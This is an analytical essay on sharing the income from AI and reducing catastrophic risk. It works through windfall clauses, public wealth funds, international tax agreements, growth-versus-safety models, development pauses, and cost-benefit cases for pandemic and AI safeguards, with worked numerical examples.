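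Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Four years of 15% annual growth would make output 75% larger, so total labour income would rise by about 31% even if labour's share fell from 60% to 45% (0.45 × 1.75/0.60 ≈ 1.31). Capital income would rise by about 140%. If output grew by less than about 7.5% a year over those four years, the same fall in labour's share would reduce total labour income.

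In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that governments answer to citizens partly because citizens fund them through taxes, and that people who only receive money from the state would have less influence over it. Huang works at Anthropic and Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. If labour's share of total income falls from 60% to 45%, workers go from paying 75% of the revenue from these taxes to paying 62%. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the government would still depend heavily on taxing workers. Labour's share would have to fall below a third before workers paid less than half of the revenue.

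Oil states are a partial precedent because they can fund themselves without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Income from AI may therefore be more dangerous to democracy where courts and elections are already weak.

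### Who would pay whom

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of a country's residents. The proposals differ in who pays, who receives the money and when.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that have signed | Potentially anyone in the world | Only once profits are enormous |
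| Public wealth fund | Companies that hand over shares, or taxpayers whose money buys them | Usually residents of the country that owns the fund | When the assets pay out |
| Tax on capital income or large fortunes | Shareholders and other rich people | The government that collects it | Every year |
| Universal payment | Whoever provides the money, often taxpayers | Every resident | Every month or year |

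A universal payment needs a separate source of revenue. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or around a tenth of the country's output. The 3% tax on very large fortunes described in the *World Inequality Report 2026* would raise over $750 billion a year worldwide, or about $90 per person. Kemp's proposed cap on personal wealth would take far more from the richest people, but only once from each fortune.

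Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and has built up a wealth fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each resident. AI profits may be harder to tax at such a high rate, because an AI company can train its next system in another country, while oil companies couldn't move the oil that lay under Norwegian waters.

### The windfall clause in numbers

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a schedule that works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each additional slice of profit. The slices depend on the size of the world economy, so they don't need adjusting for inflation or growth. A company would owe:

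- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output,
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output,
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%,
- 50% of profits above 10%.

If W is world output and P is a profit between 1% and 10% of it, the payment is

0.01 × 0.009W + 0.2 × (P − 0.01W)

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion and the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion (1% of the $1.08 trillion between those thresholds) plus $160 billion (20% of the remaining $0.8 trillion).

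| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% | $0.46 |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | 8.5% | $21 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% | $750 |

Few companies have ever earned enough to owe anything. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $161 billion in 2022, when world output was about $101 trillion, and would have owed about $600 million. Alphabet, which owns Google and is a leading AI developer, made about $132 billion in 2025, largely from advertising, and would have owed less than $200 million.

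OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI, are well below the threshold. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives a figure for the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a whole year. The companies also spend heavily on chips, electricity and staff, but neither would owe anything even if all its revenue were profit. According to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by Truthdig, Anthropic needs revenue of $600 billion a year to give investors a reasonable return. If a fifth of that were profit, Anthropic would only just reach the threshold.

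O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise costs a company little if it signs early. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting at exactly 10% a year, the rate they use, gives about $1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company. They also think the low expected cost makes the promise legal, because American courts judge a company's gift by what managers could expect when they made it.

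The same reasoning suggests that companies become less willing to sign as large profits come closer. A company with a one-in-five chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 2036 would give up about $130 billion in expected value by signing now, and its shareholders could reasonably object.

A signed clause might also be easy to avoid. A group earning $2 trillion could split into 20 companies earning $100 billion each, none of which would owe anything unless the contract counted them together. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might find loopholes or simply break their promise, and that taxation might be better overall. They favour the clause partly because it needs the agreement of a few companies rather than a political majority, and partly because the money can cross borders, which tax revenue seldom does.

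### People outside the countries that profit

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If American companies earned most of the profits from AI and the American government shared them equally among its residents, the other 96% would still receive nothing. If China did the same with its own AI profits, nearly four-fifths of the world would still be left out.

Job losses from AI may spread much further than the profits. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT's release, online job advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI relative to other occupations. The drop wasn't significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment, especially in poor countries, where many people find work through relatives or work for themselves. The International Monetary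 Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 26% in low-income ones, so the poorest countries may lose fewer jobs at first.

Countries that sell office work abroad are more vulnerable. More than a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and similar businesses, mostly for foreign clients. Suppose an American bank replaces a Philippine call centre that cost it $6 million a year with an American AI service that costs $2 million. The bank saves $4 million, the AI company earns $2 million in revenue, and the Philippines loses $6 million. The American government could tax the gains and send every American a payment, but the former call-centre workers would get none of it. They might benefit from cheap AI services, such as medical advice, but these wouldn't replace their wages.

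The Philippines would also have trouble taxing the AI company. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or some other fixed presence there. Some governments have instead taxed the revenue that foreign technology companies earn from local customers, but the United States has opposed these taxes. Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

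There are moral reasons to share this income more widely. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative AI draws its value from training data that people in many countries produced over centuries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. They concede that the human rights argument loses force once people's basic needs are met.

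This supports giving the money to the poorest people first. The $170.8 billion in the windfall example comes to $21 for each person in the world, which is a week's income for someone living on $3 a day. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If the money went only to them, each would get about $208, or roughly ten weeks' income.

### International tax cooperation

The main agreement so far is a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which more than 130 countries accepted in 2021. It covers multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. If a group reports €10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can raise its own tax to 15%. If it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect the missing €1 billion. This reduces the incentive to move profits to tax havens. But the extra revenue goes mainly to countries where companies report their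 profits or have their headquarters, so a country that loses call-centre jobs may get very little.

The agreement also depends on American cooperation. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025. A year later, the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. A country can still apply the minimum tax to profits that these groups report within its borders. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies, since most of them are American.

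A companion proposal would have done more for countries where AI companies have customers but no offices. It would have let countries tax a quarter of any profits above 10% of revenue that very large companies made from customers living there. For an AI company with revenue of €100 billion and profits of €30 billion, the excess is €20 billion, so its customers' countries could have taxed €5 billion of that between them. Negotiators published a draft treaty in 2023, but it never came into force.

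Many poorer countries have turned to the United Nations, where they have more votes. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9 to approve the terms for negotiating a tax convention. The United States left the talks at their first session in February 2025. The terms include a commitment to tax very rich people effectively, and one of two early protocols will cover cross-border services, which could include AI. Countries still had nothing to ratify in December 2026, as negotiators are due to deliver the texts in 2027.

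In November 2025, Stiglitz's committee, which South Africa had appointed during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, proposed an International Panel on Inequality modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel would have no power to tax, but it could help by tracking whether AI profits were reducing labour's share of income in many countries at once. The G20 is an unlikely sponsor because it works by consensus, and the United States boycotted that month's summit and then held the presidency for 2026. Willing governments could create the panel without the G20.

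*The Global Justice Platform* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, is far more ambitious. It includes a Global Justice Fund, and in its main scenario every country reaches an average income of €60,000 a year by 2100. The paper presents this as a starting point for discussion. If catastrophic AI is a danger within the next decade or two, the plan would mostly come too late.

### Whether sharing the income would reduce the danger

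O'Keefe and colleagues expect payments to make societies more stable. Someone who loses a job to AI but keeps the same standard of living has less reason to support a drastic political response. There is some historical evidence for this. The economists Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that riots, demonstrations and strikes tended to be more common when governments cut spending. But most riots end without endangering anyone outside the country, so payments would probably reduce global catastrophic risk much less than they reduce unrest.

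Some also hope that companies would race less if they had to share what they earned. The windfall schedule's rates are too low to have much of this effect. A company that earned $2 trillion would keep 91.5% of it, and even one that earned $20 trillion would keep 69%. Governments that want AI for military reasons would have almost as much reason to race as before. Higher rates would weaken the commercial motive more, but fewer companies would sign.

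Timing is a serious weakness of windfall clauses, which pay out only after a company has made a vast profit. An AI system could help someone design a pathogen before its developer has made any profit. Truthdig reports that the largest technology companies will spend over $800 billion on investment this year, more than their operations bring in. The most dangerous systems may therefore appear while their owners are still spending far more on AI than they earn from it. Annual taxes and public wealth funds could start sooner, but they too would make the systems safer only if governments spent the money on safety.

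Sharing income also does not change who controls AI development. A company that gives away half its profits still decides which systems to build, how carefully to test them and when to release them. An inspector with the power to stop a release would affect those decisions directly, even if the company kept all its profits.

Payments might even weaken political support for limits on dangerous AI development. People who lose their jobs to AI are likely to vote for such limits. But if they receive a dividend that rises with AI profits, they may oppose a pause that would reduce their payments. A government that relies on those profits to fund pensions may oppose it too. A fixed payment funded by general taxation would create less of this conflict.

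Capital flight limits what one country can do alone. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, twelve of its members had a general wealth tax in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Governments repealed these taxes partly because they feared that rich people would move their money abroad. The measured effect of emigration seems smaller than they feared. A study of Sweden and Denmark by Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduced the number of very wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. A government that doubled its rate from 1% to 2% would therefore still collect nearly twice as much. Much higher rates could drive away many more people. Owners of AI companies may also be unusually mobile, although their data centres, engineers and customers are not.

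People who live on universal payments would depend on whoever sends them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to roughly $1,000 a person, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore larger payments, but a Filipino who relied on money from an American company would have no vote on who runs the company or the United States.

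### Spreading ownership instead of income

Huang and Manning think income sharing would come too late to protect ordinary people's power. By the time a country needed it, they argue, the owners of AI might be strong enough to avoid the taxes, and citizens too weak to make them pay. They want governments to act earlier by spreading education, computing power and ownership of companies. They call this "predistribution", as opposed to redistribution after a few people have become rich.

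One proposal is a fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI companies. The companies might contribute shares because their work builds on publicly funded research, or in return for something they need. For example, a trucking company could hand over shares when regulators approve its driverless trucks, and some of those shares could go to the drivers who lose their jobs. Citizens could also buy bonds that finance a national AI industry and pay them a share of its returns.

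The main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans. It helped many families build property over several generations. But local officials and banks often kept black veterans from using these benefits, so a programme formally open to everyone can still leave out the people with the least power.

Russia's privatisation is a less encouraging precedent. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of Russian industry soon belonged to a small group of businessmen. A fund that paid dividends but didn't let citizens sell their stakes would avoid this problem.

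A public fund that held shares in AI companies would create its own problem, because somebody has to vote the shares. If the government votes them, it gains influence over the AI companies in addition to its control of the army and the police. If individual citizens do, each American with an equal part of a 20% stake would control about one vote in 1.7 billion. Citizens might instead appoint independent trustees and instruct them to vote for safety measures even when these reduce profits. This would give citizens a say in how the companies are run, which a cash payment cannot do, but the trustees would need enough votes to win.

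The kind of asset people own also affects the risk. Huang and Manning suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allowance for everyone, and helping poorer countries build their own AI infrastructure. Shares in an AI company would give people in those countries an income without letting them train dangerous systems. Computing power could also provide an income, but people could use it to train such systems, so providers would need to check how people used large amounts of it.

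## Whether growth or narrower measures would reduce the risk more

Governments have limited money and political attention, so a reform that lowers the risk a little can still be the wrong one to pursue first. Some critics of broad reform would put economic growth first, while others would focus on measures against particular dangers, such as better laboratory security.

### The case for putting growth first

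The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2018 that high economic growth should take priority over almost everything else. As Schmidt and Juijn summarise his reasoning, growth compounds, so over a long enough period its benefits outweigh all other considerations. After two centuries, an economy growing by 2% a year is about 52 times as large, compared with about 7 times at 1%. If redistribution slowed growth even slightly, future people might lose far more than today's poor gained. But Cowen wants growth to be sustainable, which rules out a boom that ends in nuclear war, so his case depends on how growth affects the risk of catastrophe.

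The comparison also depends on whether redistribution slows growth, which economists dispute. High taxes can discourage work and investment, but an economy also grows more slowly when poor families can't afford schooling or a business loan. Kristin Forbes found in 2000 that when inequality rose within a country, growth tended to be faster over the next few years. Jonathan Ostry and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found in 2014 that more equal countries grew faster and for longer, and that redistribution seemed to slow growth only when it was very large. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found in 2003 that growth slowed after inequality changed in either direction, which may help explain why other studies disagree. The effect probably also depends on how a government spends the money, since building schools and subsidising fuel can transfer the same amount to poor people but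 may affect growth differently.

### When faster growth makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a world in which danger rises with technology and falls with spending on safety. The model has three main variables:

- A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume.
- x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things.
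- δ is the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year.

The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how quickly danger rises with technology, and β measures how strongly it falls when people give up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if people go on consuming the same share. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, x halves and the hazard falls by half, because 2 × (½)² = ½.

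Richer people have a reason to make that choice, since they have more to lose and an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them. Another number, γ, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. At the simulation's γ of 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts that value by about 65%. If γ is above 1 and governments balance consumption and safety optimally, the hazard rises, then falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

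Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year until people are rich enough to make themselves safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18.1%. If doubling the growth rate cuts that to 50 years, the total risk falls to 9.5%.

This result assumes that the risk comes from each year spent at a given level of technology. If it comes from each discovery instead, speed doesn't change the total risk. A hundred discoveries that each carry a 0.2% risk produce a total risk of 18.1% whether scientists make them in a century or in fifty years. Faster growth would increase the total if it made each discovery more dangerous, for example because regulators couldn't keep up. If doubling the speed also doubled the risk of each discovery to 0.4%, the total would rise to 33.0%.

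Stopping all discovery would remove the risk from new technologies but not the risk from existing weapons. A 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe compounds to 86.5% over a thousand years. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that, once any risky technology exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

The gain from faster growth may still be small. In the simulation, which starts from a present hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year advance in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, although it would increase the world's potential output by 22%.

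The same reasoning shows how far redistribution would have to lower the yearly hazard to make up for slower growth. If it cut growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, fifty years of progress would take 52.6 years, and the total risk in the earlier example would rise from 9.5% to 10.0%. Also cutting the yearly hazard by 5%, from 0.2% to 0.19%, would bring the total back to 9.5%.

### What the growth model leaves out

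The model's optimistic result applies when all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures improve at their old pace turns a survivable future into one in which catastrophe is certain. They also say that their results are not a reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, because growth helps in the model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

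Governments may not choose the best balance of consumption and safety, however rich their countries become. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence that societies move towards safety as they get richer, since health has taken a growing share of total spending and research on alternative energy has risen sharply. But voters see illness all around them, so higher health spending may not mean that governments will also do more to prevent less visible dangers, such as an engineered pandemic.

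Rivalry is another problem because fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of wealth, as a comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of the model, points out. This explanation fits the history of nuclear weapons better than the model does, because the United States was the world's richest country when it built its largest arsenal.

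The turn towards safety might also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a future in which advanced AI runs the economy. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption is increasing the danger, protective measures may never follow.

Another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raises the possibility of spending a larger share of resources on safety without trying to change the rate of growth. This is closer to what most people who worry about catastrophic risk propose, and it does not require knowing whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk.

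### How long reforms take and how soon advanced AI may come

Even a reform that would work may come too late. The table shows how long some earlier reforms took.

| Reform | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's first UN proposal, 1958 | In force, 1970 | 12 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | In force, 1997 | 17 years |
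| Minimum corporate tax | OECD project on tax avoidance, 2013 | First countries apply it, 2024 | 11 years |
| Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | Target for the missing annex, May 2027 | At least 5 years |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | American proposal, September 2003 | Adopted, April 2004 | 7 months |
| Rise in the top US income tax rate from 15% to 77% | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |

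The two quick reforms had unusual advantages. Resolution 1540 targeted terrorists, whom all the great powers wanted to stop, and it didn't restrict those powers' arsenals. The United States raised taxes during a world war.

Forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave October 2032 as their central estimate for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later medians, 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record. Those dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which a system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly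 non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A treaty started now would take effect around 2039 if it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and around 2044 if it took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2039 date is several years after the Metaculus forecast but well before the institute's dates. If the early forecasts are right, only national laws, Security Council resolutions and agreements between a few governments are likely to come in time for AI. Slower reforms could still help with nuclear weapons and pathogens, which will remain dangerous whenever general AI arrives.

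### Slowing development so that institutions can catch up

One response to this mismatch is to slow the technology down. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the leading companies did not stop. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate on it, according to the news agency ANI.

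Six months would have been far too short to negotiate any of the treaties in the table. A pause of several years would probably require an agreement between the United States and China, since neither would want to stop alone. Those two countries could perhaps reach a narrow agreement fairly quickly and use the time to negotiate a broader one, but a pause cannot replace international cooperation altogether.

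A pause could reduce the risk without any new institutions if researchers used the time to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes the danger that accumulates each month the world has systems of a given ability from the danger that comes with each increase in ability. Slower AI research adds to the first, because the world spends longer at each stage, and leaves the second unchanged. But it also gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn reduces both dangers.

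*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model and starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a pause stops the danger from new increases in ability, while the danger from existing systems continues but falls as knowledge grows. Each year of safety research during the pause multiplies all later danger by about 0.36. A one-year pause before any of the danger would therefore reduce the cumulative hazard from 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance, to 0.50. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 39%, plus whatever risk existing systems posed during the pause.

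But nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces later danger. The figure in the related paper on frontier compute was chosen to fit a judgement about risk. If a year of research reduced later danger by only 10%, the pause would lower the 75% risk to about 71%.

Money can replace some of this time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, quadrupling the share of resources that goes to safety makes researchers learn 1.5 times as fast. A year of research at that pace would reduce later danger by about 79% instead of 64%. A government or company could pay for it without first persuading its rivals to stop.

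### Narrower measures

Measures of this kind don't require a world authority or a more equal distribution of wealth. Each deals with only part of the danger.

| Measure | How it would reduce the risk | Who has to act | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Finds ways to make powerful systems do what people intend, and to see how they reach decisions | Governments and companies that pay for research | Developers who ignore the results |
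| Laboratory security | Prevents leaks and thefts through better training and equipment | Laboratories and their regulators | Secret weapons programmes |
| Pathogen surveillance | Finds new diseases early by testing wastewater | Health agencies, ideally in every country | Diseases that spread faster than governments respond |
| Agreements among a few states | Limit the most dangerous weapons or AI systems | The states that can build them | New states and groups that gain the technology |

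Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose many measures like these for the United States, including prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, and methods for telling whether someone engineered a pathogen. To reduce the danger of nuclear war, they suggest taking American missiles off high alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of some of the nuclear measures.

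### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should pay for these measures even if it counts only the benefits to Americans. They use the method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, which compares the cost of a rule with the value of the lives it would save.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than 10% of humanity. It combines Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a total risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. On those figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

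They expect the whole set of measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so in a population of 330 million Americans, that reduction would save about 180,000 lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays all the costs at once, receives the benefit only after ten years and discounts it by 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

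The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest number, and it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what people now know and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting something unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year to the country, which is more than the measures are projected to cost.

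These figures are compatible with the claim that redistribution is necessary. If governments repeated the measures every decade with the same effect, a reduction of 0.1 points would lower the risk over a century from 17% to 16.2%, and one of 0.5 points would lower it to 12.7%. Someone who considers a 12.7% risk unacceptable can reasonably say that the world needs to do more, but it doesn't follow that the additional measure has to be redistribution.

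The figures do make the necessity claim harder to establish, because they show that governments have barely tried the cheap alternatives. According to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Cost-benefit analysis also suggests setting p*, the highest acceptable risk, at the level where any further reduction would cost more than it is worth. By that standard, redistribution is necessary only if it is the cheapest way to achieve some worthwhile reduction.

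Broad reforms may also have less effect once narrower measures are in place. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. The first measure adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the second only 0.25. If redistribution made outbreaks a tenth less likely, it would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk before both measures and only 0.025 afterwards.

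Redistribution has one advantage in this comparison: it mostly moves money from one person to another, whereas a laboratory uses up the money spent on it. A transfer costs society only the administration and any lost output. A wealth tax could therefore pass a cost-benefit test by helping poor people, even if it did almost nothing for safety.

Some safeguards do need institutions that get states to share costs. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points wouldn't be worth the price to the United States alone, but it would be worth it to a group of countries that shared the cost.

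### Why governments do not act on such analysis

Defenders of broad reform can reply that if these measures would do so much good for so little money, some deeper fault must be stopping governments from funding them. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes three possible faults: politicians may not know enough about the danger, may not care enough about the future, or may work within institutions that penalize planning ahead. Elections reward quick and visible results, and some officials depend on companies that want short-term profits. Founders Pledge is uncertain how much these faults affect policy or how much reform would help.

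Shulman and Thornley agree that governments neglect the danger, but they don't mention inequality when they explain why. They say that people find it hard to imagine a global catastrophe, and that anyone who campaigns to prevent one bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Both would be true even in a country where everyone had the same income. Shulman and Thornley think a few committed campaigners could overcome these obstacles by putting the issue on the political agenda.

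Past behaviour doesn't clearly show that unequal countries cannot act. In 2020 the United States, one of the most unequal rich countries, committed more than $10 billion to COVID-19 vaccines, though only after the virus had begun killing people. Regulators authorised the first vaccine within a year. Finland, which is much more equal, keeps emergency stockpiles and has shelters for most of its population, but its long border with Russia may also explain these preparations.

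Another problem with the reply is that a government too captured by the rich to pay for the $400 billion set is even less likely to cap personal wealth at $10 million. The set, which includes vaccines and wastewater tests, would cost about $120 per American per year and would threaten few rich people's interests.

Capture is a better explanation when a safeguard would hurt a powerful industry, as limits on AI development would. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that the danger depends on technical problems and also on market structure, resource constraints and institutions, which affect how developers balance speed against safety. This gives governments a reason to change the rules under which AI companies compete, which they could do without changing the national distribution of wealth.

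Some institutional reforms are modest enough to count as narrower measures. Founders Pledge favours political representation for future generations, for example through a commissioner or parliamentary committee, and points to bodies concerned with the future in Finland, Singapore and Britain. A parliament can create such a body with an ordinary vote, although a committee that can only advise may have little influence.

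### Changing people before institutions

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the obstacle is human nature. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care much less about strangers and future generations than about relatives and neighbours. In their view, voters who feel this way won't elect governments that make large sacrifices to prevent a distant catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral enhancement, which would use drugs or other biological methods, alongside education, to make people more altruistic and fair. If they are right, redistribution and world government won't be possible until enough people have changed.

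The most obvious objection is that no such drug exists. The hormone oxytocin once seemed promising because a 2005 experiment found that it made people more trusting, but a larger 2020 study failed to reproduce the result. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin made people favour their own group, which could worsen rivalry between countries.

Moral enhancement would also face the problem it is supposed to solve. Voters who won't pay for vaccines against a future pandemic are unlikely to accept a drug that changes their character for the sake of future generations. A government that forced the drug on them would need the kind of power that critics of a world authority fear. The philosopher John Harris objects that making people unable to choose wrongly would take away their freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who is strongly motivated to do right is still free, as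 good people are now.

Countries eradicated smallpox and phased out CFCs by making cooperation cheap or profitable, which suggests that people's motives don't have to change first. Better motives would help most against people who want to cause a disaster, but by Bostrom's estimate even halving the number of would-be attackers, whether through drugs or redistribution, would achieve little.

### Whether fear of collapse builds support for redistribution

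Campaigners who link inequality to catastrophe may hope that fear will persuade people to accept redistribution. Kirkland, Klebl and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of anomie in society shape support for wealth redistribution*, found that anomie, the belief that a society's shared morals and leadership are falling apart, influences people in two opposite ways.

In the first study, 573 Americans answered questions about redistribution and anomie, the perception that society is breaking down. Anomie had almost no correlation with support for redistribution (0.02). But people who perceived more breakdown were more likely to want drastic change (0.42), which went with greater support, and more likely to think the government would misuse the money (0.55), which went with less. In a statistical model, each standard deviation of anomie raised support by 0.19 standard deviations through the desire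 for change and lowered it by 0.20 through the expectation of misuse, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

Kirkland and colleagues had planned this study as an experiment, but their attempt to change how people saw American society had only a weak effect, so they analysed the correlations instead. They found the same pattern in Britain. In a third study, participants read about a fictional society with either high or low anomie. Aarhus University's *When society feels like it is crumbling, people may want bold change* reports that those who read about an unstable, mistrustful society wanted major change more and also worried more that its government would misuse the money. This is better evidence of cause and effect, though people may react differently to their own country.

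The finding complicates the argument that inequality leads to catastrophe by destroying trust. If that argument is right, the societies that most need redistribution will also be the ones whose citizens least trust a government to carry it out. Warnings of collapse could also help authoritarian politicians. Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, reports experimental evidence that a sense of breakdown makes people feel politically powerless and more receptive to such leaders.

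On average, the Americans in the first study supported a wealth tax on the richest 0.1% (5.40 on a scale from 1 to 7), even though they also tended to agree that the government would misuse money taken from the rich (5.11). Reformers might gain support by sending the revenue directly to residents, which would leave officials with less to misuse, although the study did not test this.

An appeal to fairness may work better than an appeal to fear. In the same study, the belief that large inequalities are unfair had a correlation of 0.76 with support for redistribution, about twice that of the desire for drastic change. *Left-leaning support for redistribution stems from perceived unfairness rather than malicious envy* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study with a similar conclusion about people's motives. The similarity of the questions may explain part of the 0.76 correlation, since someone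 who calls inequality unfair has nearly said that the government should reduce it.
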